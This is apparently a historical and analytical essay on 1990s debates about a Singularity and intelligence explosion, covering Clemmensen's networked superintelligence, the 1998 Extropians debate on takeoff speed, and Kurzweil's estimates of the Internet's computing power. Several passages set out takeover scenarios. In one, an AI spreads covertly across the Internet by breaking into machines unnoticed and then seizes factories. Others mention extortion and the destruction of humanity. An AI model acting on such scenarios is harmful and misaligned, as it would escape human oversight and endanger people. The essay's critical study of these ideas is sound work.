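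The student would soon limit the speed of improvement. If his own thinking takes up a quarter of each round, even an infinitely fast computer can make the rounds only four times as fast. At one decision a second, he could make 14,400 decisions between two and six in the morning, but he would have no time to check any of them. People can make quick decisions in a flight simulator because they see the result immediately and a crash does no harm, whereas a programmer may not find out for days that a change was a mistake. The essay relies on future software to turn such problems into pictures that a person can judge at a glance, and Clemmensen admits that he doesn't "know a whole lot" about decision support.

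The entity could escape this limit by automating the student's share of the work, but that would require the pure AI that Clemmensen thought too difficult.

### Spreading over the Internet of 1996

Clemmensen compared the Internet to pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance turns it to ice. The water stands for the unused computing power, and the seed crystal for the missing software. But a seed crystal already has the structure of ice, which the surrounding water only has to copy, while the student's program is a prototype whose design copying wouldn't finish.

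Copying the program would have been easy. A good home modem of 1996 carried 28,800 bits per second, so it could have transferred a one-megabyte program in about five minutes. Breaking into computers quickly was also possible. In November 1988, a self-copying program by the graduate student Robert Morris reached thousands of machines within hours. But it worked only on certain Unix computers, and it slowed them so badly that their administrators soon noticed. Clemmensen's student would have had to break into many different systems without attracting attention, which was harder.

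Once the program was in place, the copies would have had trouble working together, because a desktop computer could read its own memory more than ten thousand times faster than a modem could deliver data. Many home computers were connected for only an hour or two a day, and most of the machines that stayed online shared their lines with other users. Webmind's designers later ran into the same limit.

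Some of the work would have suited such a network. The program could send a different version of itself to each computer, have each one run the same tests, and collect only the scores. This is the kind of work Hanson called grunge work, and a million machines would do it far faster than a few. The program would find faster versions more easily than cleverer ones, because speed is easy to measure automatically and nobody had a good automatic test of technical creativity. The third stage is therefore plausible as a way of tuning a program that already works, but it gives little reason to expect that a program slightly better than a person would become vastly better by the next morning.

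Bryan Moss, another subscriber, objected in 1998 that an intelligence spread over a network conflicted with how networks, software and hardware then worked, and would emerge only under special, possibly engineered, conditions. Clemmensen replied that the first small intelligence would be engineered, which explains how it would start but not whether the network could run it.

### Factories, experiments and local knowledge

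The fourth stage involves physical production, and a factory needs time to cut, assemble, test and deliver a machine tool, however intelligent its customer is. Clemmensen allowed for this only by imagining that the >Web would find the best-equipped companies and those eager enough for work to start at once. Three weeks might be enough to get some tools from stock, but it is very little time to design new kinds of machine, build them, find their faults and build them again.

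Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computer scientist on the list, thought the whole process would take at least a few years and involve thousands of people. In May 1998 he pointed out that no one person can build a car from scratch, because the knowledge required, from mining to electronics, is spread across industry. A superintelligence might need equally varied skills, with communities testing different solutions. He also mentioned physical delays, serious mistakes and the third of their lives that people spend asleep.

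Clemmensen hoped the superintelligence could avoid most of this by calculation, writing in August 1996 that it would soon work things out *ab initio* (from first principles) faster than it could learn them from a person. That might spare it some chemistry experiments, but it couldn't work out from physics which warehouse has a lathe in stock or which foreman knows how to fix one.

Eric Watt Forste made a similar point, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that much useful knowledge is local, scattered among millions of people, and available to others only through prices. Forste concluded that a superintelligence would do better to trade with five billion people than to build its own network of sensors and machines. Clemmensen replied that people would be useful only for a short time, since robots would need no contracts or managers. He may be right about the long run, but his timetable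 covers the short run, when the >Web would still depend on human suppliers working at human speed.

Clemmensen summarised the disagreement fairly in May 1998. He called his own view the "spike", in which one person, or at most a few, begins a transition lasting days or weeks, and Sandberg's view the "swell", in which much of society takes part over perhaps a decade. He conceded that history favoured the swell, because movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified intelligence without causing a spike. He argued that a spike can happen only once, so its absence from history proves nothing. But in the essay he uses history, including the printing press and the computer, to show that progress accelerates, and if the past is no guide to the spike, that evidence doesn't support one either.

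### Whether to build a "good" version

Clemmensen wanted the Singularity to come as soon as possible. He used the letter S for whatever exists after it, and argued that if S is bad, delay probably won't help. If S is good, everyone who dies during the delay could have been saved, and more species will become extinct. He also thought it futile to wait in order to design a good S, because another group would create one first, or the finished S would have been good anyway, or it would turn out bad whatever its designers did.

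A student could use the same reasoning to skip revision, since he will either pass or fail. The reasoning works only if what people do doesn't affect the outcome, and Clemmensen gives no argument that the design of S doesn't affect whether it turns out good or bad. Even a small effect would matter. In the mid-1990s, about 50 million of the world's 5.8 billion people died each year. Suppose a good S would end death and a bad one would kill everybody. During a five-year delay, 250 million people would die, but if the delay raised the chance of a good S by five percentage points, it would save an expected 290 million.

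The essay also contradicts itself. Among other dangers, Clemmensen warns that the first human collaborators will "profoundly" affect the nature of the >Web, so racists or fascists might make it "do something weird" until it outgrows their ideas. During that time, by his own account, it would be taking over the Internet and the factories. He doesn't explain why it would outgrow those ideas. In August he told the mailing list that greater intelligence is a useful step towards almost any goal, but an entity that makes itself more intelligent to serve a goal has a reason to keep that goal.

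Other subscribers thought the design did matter. In August 1996, More argued that researchers should pay attention to the values they build into superintelligences, which might live in the computer networks people depended on and could use that position for extortion. Sandberg agreed, but thought values might be hard to program and an AI might have to acquire them by growing up among people. Nick Bostrom listed three ways a first superhuman AI could turn out bad: its makers could program it wrongly, they could be bad people, or all sufficiently intelligent beings might converge on values hostile to us, the only case of the three in which careful design would be futile.

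By September, Clemmensen seemed to have changed his mind. He wrote that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it had the goal of actively preserving humanity, and that he was still trying to work out how to further that goal. The next day he gave the example of a superintelligence that converts all available resources into computing capacity. He also hoped that his own morality might carry over if he were part of the first superintelligence, a hope that would be pointless if the starting values made no difference.

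His remark about rival groups is the better part of the argument, because a careful team may lose to a careless one. How much this matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If one student can do everything overnight, nobody has time to react. Sandberg expected a succession of lesser minds to come first, from which people would learn about the risks. Clemmensen replied that those would be pure AIs, whereas a collaboration includes a human from the start. That is a fair answer about subhuman minds, but he had recommended collaboration software because people could develop it gradually and use it at every stage. Weaker collaborations would then come before the decisive one, and people could learn from them.

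Others on the list shared his impatience. In November 1996 Yudkowsky announced a Web page called "Staring Into The Singularity", whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He later worked on how to make a self-improving AI safe.

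## The September 1998 debate on the Extropians mailing list

Robin Hanson thought arguments about the Singularity covered so much ground that nobody tested any one idea properly. In the summer of 1998 he tried to organise a discussion of Vinge's version alone. He invited 34 people to comment, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen people, including Hanson, wrote comments, and Vinge replied to them. Then, from 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

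Heylighen, Gregory Stock and Kevin Kelly were on Hanson's list of invitations but didn't write comments, and neither did Clemmensen or I. J. Good. The thirteen commenters were therefore mostly novelists, Extropians and scientists, and almost none of them argued for the collective claim. The novelist David Brin came closest. He had never liked Teilhard's merged humanity, at least in the versions where it thinks one thought at a time. He preferred the arrangement in his novel *Earth*, in which people stay separate while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness, but he gave no reason to expect it.

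Vinge contributed most of the debate's new ideas about networks. On 16 September he ranked the possible futures by likelihood and put a sudden takeoff from small processors scattered through everyday objects at the top.

### From "unknowable" to a question of speed

Many of the comments were objections to Vinge's word "unknowable". In an interview published as *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), he had said that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable", and had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything, but that people can, and so should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own. He begged Vinge to disown the word, because it had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the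 subject at all.

The programmer Hal Finney added that even insects cope fairly well with people. A butterfly has no idea what a person is, but it only needs to avoid large animals. Perhaps people could predict superhuman minds in the same limited way. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, with extraordinarily good "intuition" supplied by everything going on beneath it. His formal claim became that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

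For Hanson, this left timing as the central issue, because he thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might become very strange over a billion years. Vinge thought it would probably take a few decades to create superhuman AI and a few more years for the world to become hard to imagine. He supported this with the analogy from his 1993 paper that human foresight works much faster than natural selection, and computer simulation will work faster still.

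Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when processors do, and pointed out two difficulties. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while the only processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but economic growth did not speed up much.

Finney suggested that there might be a threshold. Computers still did only a tiny share of the world's thinking, he argued, but if they had good methods for solving problems, and their total power came to exceed that of all human brains by a factor of thousands and then millions, the world's ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if total computing power were the right measure, and it kept growing at its present rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing, since economies usually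 take decades to double, but he wasn't sure it was fast enough to match what Vinge had in mind.

### Easy gains, slow institutions and fast insects

In his written comment, Hanson imagines an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. If the job never gets harder, the result is an intelligence explosion. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so the later years add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new task, then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had not accelerated, because the design problems had also become harder.

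Students and factory workers aren't very good comparisons, because they can't redesign the brains they learn with. Chip designers are a much better comparison, because each generation of chips helped them design the next.

Yudkowsky answered that minds don't improve smoothly. He expected a seed AI, his term for an AI designed to understand and improve its own program, to advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In a passage that Hanson quoted back to him, he described the history of AI as a few big wins among a mass of failures. Hanson thought AI had needed many small insights, which took years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another subscriber, asked what would happen if a billion small insights were needed but their rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson said he would first have to hear why the rate should rise. Both sides were interpreting the same forty years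 of research, which couldn't do much to settle the matter because no program had got very far at improving itself.

Max More found human-level AI plausible but doubted that it would lead to a Singularity. The world already had plenty of human-level intelligence, he argued, and even cognitive scientists hadn't worked out how to make people smarter. A very fast artificial scientist would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would also need money and the cooperation of companies and people who worked at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise first. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which billions of people with better tools, working in well-connected corporations, would matter more than a lone superintelligence.

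The novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, that those who went through the Singularity would still depend on everybody else for power and supplies. Vinge replied that he expected them to have their own infrastructure soon. He also told Anders Sandberg that new technology would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. He gave no examples. His claim might be true of software, but it is harder to believe of power stations.

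Alexander Chislenko, who was designing a model economy of software agents, objected that more memory and speed would not be enough to produce greater intelligence. If we can already simulate the intelligence of a small insect, he wrote, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better design methods, which somebody would have to invent or evolve automatically. Evolution works badly where each trial is slow, as with spacecraft, or where a failed trial could kill people, as with the software in a nuclear power station.

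Chislenko also distrusted predictions made by extending growth curves. He said people had expected explosive growth in population, then in energy use, then in space travel, and had turned to computer speed when the earlier curves flattened. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

Vinge agreed that people pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest. But he thought computers were worth watching anyway, because a connection between powerful computation and superhuman intelligence was plausible. Chislenko had questioned that connection, so Vinge's reply doesn't answer him. Vinge's 1993 example of a very fast dog makes much the same point as the insects.

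### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge may have made the best argument against the Singularity in the exchange. In reply to More, he imagined an essay written in 2050, after nothing remarkable had happened, to explain why this had been obvious all along. He supposed the essay would cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power.

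In other words, every doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount to what the software can do. If computers double in power every eighteen months, they double twenty times in thirty years, which is about a millionfold improvement. If the last twenty doublings had taken software from nothing to its present level, the next twenty would make it only twice as effective, despite another millionfold increase in computing power.

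Vinge said he was not claiming this as a true principle, and admitted that he had given no way to measure the "effectiveness" of software. He described a pattern in which large systems would keep failing as engineers tried to make many computers work together. The Y2K problem, the fault expected in old programs when the year 2000 arrived, would be the first famous case. He repeated the formula almost word for word seven years later in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005).

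He also suggested how to tell which outcome was more likely. If people still spoke of "software engineering" and wanted every program to behave in a fully determined way, he would bet on Murphy. He thought the Singularity was likely if builders of the most powerful systems turned to biological methods, getting the performance they wanted without specifying every step. In ten or fifteen years, those systems might then best be described as animals. He thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had with dogs, because biological methods might be more reliable than conventional engineering for very large systems.

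This is one of the few testable predictions in the debate. It also bears directly on networks, because he expected conventional software to fail at coordinating huge numbers of computers.

### Vinge's message of 16 September

By the second week, several people wanted to know which future Vinge was defending. Hanson forwarded Vinge's answer to the list on 16 September. Vinge said that his basic point left the form of the future open, and that for planning purposes he sorted the possibilities into three: the Singularity might not happen or nobody might recognise it, there might be a hard takeoff, or there might be a soft takeoff.

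He then reviewed the four routes from his 1993 paper. He said AI had a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". Intelligence amplification (IA), he said, might develop slowly and then become explosive, and it could also take people by surprise by emerging from research that didn't seem relevant to the public. He listed "growing out of the Internet" and biology without comment.

Two more possibilities had impressed him since 1993. One was fine-grained distributed systems, very large numbers of small networked processors embedded in everyday objects, which he thought could lead to some interesting kinds of Singularity. The other was Metaman, Stock's picture of humanity and its technology as one organism. He found this much more plausible because of Stock, whom he misnamed "Greg Stockman", and he expected it to come with "a very 'gentle' take off".

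Finally he gave his odds, after warning that betting on such things was foolish. These were his rankings on the morning of 15 September 1998:

| Rank | What happens | People's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution | None mentioned |
| 2 | No Singularity, because nobody learns to manage the complexity of software | They remain the most intelligent beings around |
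| 3 (tied) | IA | Technology makes them more intelligent |
| 3 (tied) | Metaman | They are parts of the larger organism |

In 1993 Vinge had written that the Internet might bring the Singularity before anything else did. Five years later, he ranked both of the routes that include people below the possibility that there would be no Singularity. He didn't rank the Internet separately. In effect, its role went to Metaman, in which people and machines form the larger mind together, and to embedded processors, where machines might form one without people.

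He ranked the routes but gave no probabilities, so the ranking doesn't show how much more likely he thought one was than the next. If the chances were, say, 30%, 25%, 20% and 20%, the two routes that involve people would together be more likely than the first. Ordinary AI in a laboratory doesn't appear in the ranking, though he had just said it was likely to have a hard takeoff. He may have meant to include it in the first entry, as the program that the small processors would run.

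If so, Vinge was making the hardware claim; otherwise, he may have been making the awakening claim. His 1993 remark about devices that seem to waken was ambiguous in the same way. He wrote of the "evolutionary path" of such systems, which could mean their technical development or something more like breeding. He didn't say which in the message, or explain why the takeoff would be so hard. One possible reason is that a mind made of embedded processors would already be connected to the world's equipment when it arrived, so it would have less need to wait for the factories and institutions that More thought would slow it down.

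The top two entries also depend on the same question, because billions of small processors, all affecting one another, would be about as complicated as any system yet proposed. If engineers or some biological method could make them work together, Vinge expected the fastest kind of takeoff. If not, they would be among the first systems to collapse under Murphy's Counterpoint.

### Where "hard" and "soft" takeoff came from

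The earliest traceable use of "soft take-off" is in Hanson's written comment, which quotes the phrase as Vinge's, along with an estimate that such a takeoff would last "about a century". The comments were online by 17 August 1998, when *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998) announced the debate to the list. Vinge must have used the phrase before then, possibly in an interview, though it isn't in the one with Kelly.

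Vinge used the term "hard take-off" a little later, in his replies to the comments, which Hanson was quoting by 7 September. Vinge imagined two countries with military programs to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the last few hours they would take very big risks. He thought this "might be a real extinction event". He also wrote that he expected a very fast transition but hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be much safer.

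Others were using similar language. On 12 September Yudkowsky wrote that IA would have "a relatively long takeoff time", because technology has to improve minds, which then have to improve the technology, whereas an AI improves itself in one step. On 17 September he contrasted a "Strong" Singularity with a "Soft" one, and said he couldn't think of a major technologist in the field who had heard of the Strong version and preferred the Soft. The message of 16 September is the earliest found that presents "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" as the two ways a Singularity could go.

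It doesn't define "hard" or "soft", and their meanings seem to have shifted. By 2005 Vinge was calling a transition of years soft, and suggesting that a hard one might take less than 100 hours. A ten-year takeoff would clearly be soft by that standard, but it could have been difficult to classify in 1998, when soft meant about a century.

### The recursive Moore's Law

Hanson responded to Vinge's message the same day with "O.K. Uncle", an American way of admitting defeat. He had wanted Vinge to defend a specific analysis, but concluded that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint is partly fair, because Vinge had ranked a very hard takeoff first and his only argument for its speed was still the analogy from 1993.

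Yudkowsky had warned Hanson about this a few days earlier. He thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and that people should argue about a particular AI design. Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's concept to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". But with Vinge out of the argument, Hanson turned to Yudkowsky's page "Staring Into The Singularity", the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth.

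The argument begins with computers that double in speed about every two years and match human minds around 2035. These computers then take over the research and need two years to double their speed. The next doubling takes another two years of thinking, but they now think twice as fast, so only one calendar year passes. The one after that takes six months. As in the earlier example of Good's machine, the endless series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... adds up to four years, after which computing power is infinite.

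In *Whose fault are the infinities?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked the list whether he had been the first to let the series run to infinity. He dated the original page to early 1996 and credited Vinge and Good with the underlying idea of feedback.

The same sum can illustrate Hanson's point about easy gains, although nobody in the debate worked it out this way. If each doubling requires *r* times as much work as the one before, and the researchers still think twice as fast each time, then each doubling takes *r*/2 times as long as the last. If *r* is below 2, the total is 2 + 2(*r*/2) + 2(*r*/2)² + … = 4/(2 − *r*) years.

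| How much harder each doubling is (*r*) | Years for the first four doublings | Time to infinite speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | never |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | never |

At *r* = 2, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and computer speed keeps doubling every two years, much as it did when people designed the computers. Above 2, progress slows down. In Yudkowsky's version *r* is 1, so his whole dispute with Hanson could depend on the value of *r*, which neither of them had measured.

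Hanson observed that doubling times had not fallen in proportion to the number of people working on computer hardware, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time. If research effort grows while the doubling time stays the same, the work must be getting harder at the same rate. For example, if effort rose by 20% with each doubling, the work would get 20% harder each time, so *r* would be 1.2 and the runaway would take five years.

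Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, gave a reason to think the figure was higher. Yudkowsky had written that "constant, unenhanced minds" were responsible for Moore's law. Sullivan pointed out that engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and probably couldn't have built the current chips without earlier ones. So this feedback was already running and had produced steady exponential growth. If better computers had made the engineers twice as productive with each doubling, *r* would be 2 and there would be no runaway.

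They probably had not helped as much as that, since much of the work still went on at the speed of human thought. So the history of chips is consistent with a runaway once machines do all of the research, but it does not support the assumption that each doubling is as easy as the last.

More's objection changes the calculation in a different way. If manufacturing and testing a new chip takes at least three months, however fast its designers think, the doubling times in Yudkowsky's version would fall to three months and stay there. Computing power would then grow sixteenfold every year but never become infinite.

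Yudkowsky replied on 18 September that he had meant the calculation to illustrate positive feedback, and that as an actual scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He said nothing justified extending the doublings for ever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He called it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve the minds that make it, past human progress is no longer a guide.

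That is a reasonable use of a simple model, but the disclaimer weakens the argument more than he seemed to think. A least case should be one that everybody can accept, and this one assumes that the doublings don't get harder, which Hanson denied.

In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. With substantially less, it would probably take ten years, and he thought he could manage it with "a substantial fraction of the current Internet". He concluded that humanity already had the necessary resources and had passed the point of no return in 1996. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year after the AI was running.

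Yudkowsky didn't estimate how many machines he would need, or explain how a single mind would cope with the slow connections between them. The reason he gave for expecting to succeed was "Because I, personally, think I can do it". The engineers at Webmind were also confident at the time, and were just beginning to find out how much of a mind they would have to program by hand. Hanson and Yudkowsky continued to disagree about takeoff for years, notably in a 2008 debate that became a book they wrote with colleagues.

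### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

In his message of 16 September, Vinge mentioned that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference on artificial intelligence had said the Metaman kind of Singularity happened centuries ago. Sullivan had made the same case in a post called "Singularity: been there, done that" three days before Vinge's message reached the list.

Sullivan was responding to a 1996 essay that Vinge had attached to his replies. In the essay, Vinge looked for gentler models of evolution than the struggle between animals. Bacteria swap genes across a very wide range of types, so the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. Business corporations merge, split and change size, and their knowledge can survive when they fail. Vinge imagined a future network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, that would combine to work on a very hard problem,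 then break up into smaller selves, perhaps of merely human size.

Sullivan thought this was a fair description of the present. In his account, Western economies are an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and wishes through language, writing and prices. Companies in Silicon Valley form, dissolve and form again with the same people in new combinations. During the Second World War the economy reorganized itself to produce weapons and soldiers on an enormous scale, and most of that organization dissolved afterwards. Later, enough people agreed to send something to the Moon, and they went back to other work when the effort became too expensive.

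He had also heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel. If so, intelligences already exist that can make things too complicated for any person to understand. The chief executive who makes the final decision has an ordinary human consciousness, but the decision draws on far more thinking than one person could do. This closely resembles the superhuman that Vinge had described to Hanson, whose top level was no deeper than a person but had a vast amount of processing below it.

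Sullivan therefore expected direct links between brains to have little effect above the level of the individual. They would transform individual lives, and might end individuality altogether, but groups would still work by the same process that companies already use, with cheaper training and perhaps more honest cooperation. Linking brains wouldn't even guarantee good sense, since single brains are full of slips and contradictions although their parts are very well connected. An economist might notice only a modest rise in national income.

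The aircraft is good evidence that a group can do what its best member can't. This is more than USENET had shown, and it supports part of the collective claim. A firm also has more definite goals than a network of strangers, so Gotts's question about whose problem the whole is solving applies less to it. But very little of this depends on computers. Sullivan credited money, writing, contracts and trust, which would make the Internet a helpful late addition to a mind that already existed.

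On this view, the word "Singularity" loses most of its meaning, because Sullivan's superhuman minds had existed for centuries without making the future unpredictable. People could still forecast next year's car sales fairly well, for example.

The argument is more damaging to the idea of an intelligence explosion. If firms are superhuman minds, then superhuman minds have long been designing better products and better firms, yet the world economy still grows by only a few per cent a year. Defenders of the idea can reply that a firm is an unusual kind of mind, because it can reorganise its staff but can't redesign them or make them think faster. That seems right, and it would also be true of Metaman as long as its most intelligent parts were people. This fits Vinge's expectation that this takeoff would be the gentle one.

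## Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book and the Internet's spare computing power

Yudkowsky told a mailing list in 1998 that a substantial fraction of the Internet would be enough hardware for a superhuman mind. A few months later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the general public a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil had built the first reading machine for the blind and spent decades on programs that recognise speech and print. He predicted that computers would match the speed and memory of the human brain by about 2020. He also predicted that humans would no longer be the most intelligent beings on the planet by the end of the century, though he added that this depended on how one defined "human".

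### What the book says about the Internet

Kurzweil says that the Internet's unused computing power already exceeds that of a human brain. Most computers on the Internet are idle at any given moment, he points out, and typing text uses less than 1% of a notebook computer's capacity. Special software could combine this unused power into one large parallel computer, while owners kept priority on their own machines. He mentions Jini, a Sun Microsystems networking project, as a step in this direction. In the chapter on 2009, which he writes as if that year had arrived, he describes people harvesting the unused power to create "virtual parallel supercomputers" with the capacity of a human brain.

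Kurzweil's timetable doesn't depend on the Internet's spare computing power. In the same chapter, he also expects ordinary supercomputers to reach the brain's capacity. By 2019 he expects a single device costing $4,000 ($1,000 according to the table of contents) to do the same, which would make the Internet's spare power unnecessary.

The Internet doesn't become conscious in the chapters on 2009, 2019 and 2029. The machines that claim to be conscious in 2029 are individuals. One of them is George, the virtual assistant of Molly, an invented reader who questions Kurzweil at the end of each chapter. George downloads whatever knowledge he wants from the Web and makes it part of himself.

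The book comes closer to the collective claim when it describes minds merging. By 2029 implants connect people to the worldwide network, and users can keep a computing process private, share it with a group or open it to everyone. Virtual people can combine or split up, which complicates the census Molly is helping to plan. By 2099 there is no clear distinction between humans and computers, and most conscious beings have no permanent body. This resembles Vinge's strongly superhuman minds, but Kurzweil has people reach this state gradually, by buying one useful product after another.

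### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his dates on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology improves exponentially because each advance provides better tools for making the next. He also thought the rate of improvement was rising. By his account, computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the late 1990s.

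Kurzweil points out in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that the law doesn't assume Moore's law will continue. Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off, and engineers respond by switching to another. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) counts five such technologies in a century of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

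Kurzweil estimated in the book that the most advanced computers of the day were about a million times simpler than the brain. Closing that gap takes twenty doublings, which at one a year gives a date of 2019. He allowed for an error of one or two powers of ten, but this moves the date by only three to seven years. The doubling time matters far more, since a doubling every two years instead of every year would move the date to 2039.

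The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted Kurzweil's curves and asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil had chosen milestones that fitted the trend he wanted to find. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier could imagine a calculating device from 1901 that was better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for the price of computing, which anybody can measure, but it works less well for the history of technology in general, because people can disagree about which inventions count as milestones.

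Some of Kurzweil's hardware predictions were fairly accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and by then graphics cards costing a few hundred dollars could do that, though ordinary processors could not. Supercomputers passed his figure for the brain about four years later than he predicted. In 2019, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could perform roughly 100 trillion low-precision operations per second, about 1/200 of his figure for the brain. He did worse at predicting habits, as he expected people to dictate most of their text by 2009.

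### Copying the software from the brain

A sufficiently fast computer still needs a program, and Kurzweil expected much of it to come from the brain. In his chapter on 2009, researchers have begun to scan the brains of people who have recently died and study living brains with magnetic resonance imaging. By 2019 they are starting to understand how brain regions process information. By 2029 they have decoded many of the brain's several hundred regions, though fewer than half, and engineers have built faster versions of them. Kurzweil didn't think a complete map was necessary, because programmers could combine the decoded regions with other methods, including artificial neural networks and programs that evolve.

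In 2001 Kurzweil offered some evidence that this would work. The researcher Lloyd Watts had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and had used the models to help a speech-recognition program pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's basic design couldn't be very complicated, because the useful part of the human genome came to only 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word. The wiring of an adult brain contains about a million times more information. He attributed the difference to random growth followed by learning.

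The genome argument shows that a short set of instructions can produce a brain, but those instructions work only inside a growing body and rely heavily on its chemistry. To run them on a computer, researchers must either simulate that chemistry or find out what it achieves. Hearing was also a good place to start, since researchers know what sounds go in and can test what a listener hears. They have no equivalent test for the brain regions people use to plan a career.

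According to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil thought the dispute about hardware had largely ended within three years of the book's publication, leaving only the software in question. His plans for hardware and software depended little on the Internet. A laboratory could scan a brain and run the resulting program on its own computer. The language models of the 2020s are neural networks, one of the methods he recommended, but they learned mainly from enormous collections of text, much of it from the Web, and brain scans contributed little to their development.

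### Adding up the computers of 1999

Kurzweil estimated that the brain can perform 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second. He multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and about 200 calculations per second per connection.

Hans Moravec reached a much lower figure by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and movement. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), he estimated that doing the retina's work would take a billion computations per second. He scaled this up to the whole brain and concluded that ten thousand supercomputers, or a million personal computers, would be enough. In *Robot* (1999), he raised the total to 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second. That is still 200 times lower than Kurzweil's estimate, because a program can often get the same result as a group of neurons without imitating each connection.

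Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009. If speeds doubled every year, a $1,000 computer in 1999 performed about a billion, which is reasonable for a new home computer of the time. The Internet had 72.4 million hosts at the end of 1999, but only about 13 million would have replied to a test message if the share was the same as in January 1996. Many of those machines would also have been old, and a three-year-old computer would have had an eighth of the speed of a new one.

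| Computers counted | Calculations per second | Brains, by Kurzweil's estimate | Brains, by Moravec's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 72.4 million hosts, all new | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.6 | 720 |
| The 13 million likely to reply, all new | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.65 | 130 |
| The 13 million likely to reply, all three years old | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.08 | 16 |

Kurzweil's claim that the Internet already had more spare computing power than a brain was therefore plausible but uncertain on his own figures, and fairly safe on Moravec's. The largest and smallest estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000, and much of that gap comes from disagreement about the brain's computing power.

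Moravec's *Robot* instead proposes that industry build general-purpose robots in four generations, roughly matching a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a human in 2040. Each generation would fund the development of the next. The plan doesn't use the Internet's spare computing power. Networks become important only after robots have overtaken people, when Moravec imagines the robots' descendants turning ordinary matter into a vast "cyberspace" of interacting minds.

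### What the connections could carry

The totals in the table assume that the computers can work together without waiting for one another. Suppose that a program in 1999 simulated a human brain connection by connection, using Kurzweil's estimates, and was divided equally among all 72.4 million hosts. Each computer would simulate about 1,400 neurons with 1.4 million connections, and each connection would need a new signal 200 times a second. If the neurons were connected at random, nearly all of these signals would come from other computers. Even at one bit per signal, every computer would have to receive about 280 million bits per second. A good modem of 1999 could receive at most 56,000 bits per second, so simulating one second of thought would take about 83 minutes.

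A real brain would be easier to divide, because many of its connections are short and most neurons are silent most of the time. But even if careful planning kept 99% of the signals inside each computer, one second of thought would still take about 50 seconds by modem. A company's leased line might carry 1.5 million bits per second, but all the computers in the office would have to share it.

Delay causes a separate problem. Each round of signals in the simulated brain lasts 5 milliseconds, but a message sent by modem took about 100 milliseconds to reach a distant computer. If the computers waited for each other after every round, the brain would run about twenty times too slowly, even if the messages were tiny. Faster equipment can't entirely solve this, because light in a glass fibre takes about 80 milliseconds to get from New York to Sydney. The brain would be too slow for conversation,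 like the Mailman, an AI in Vinge's *True Names*.

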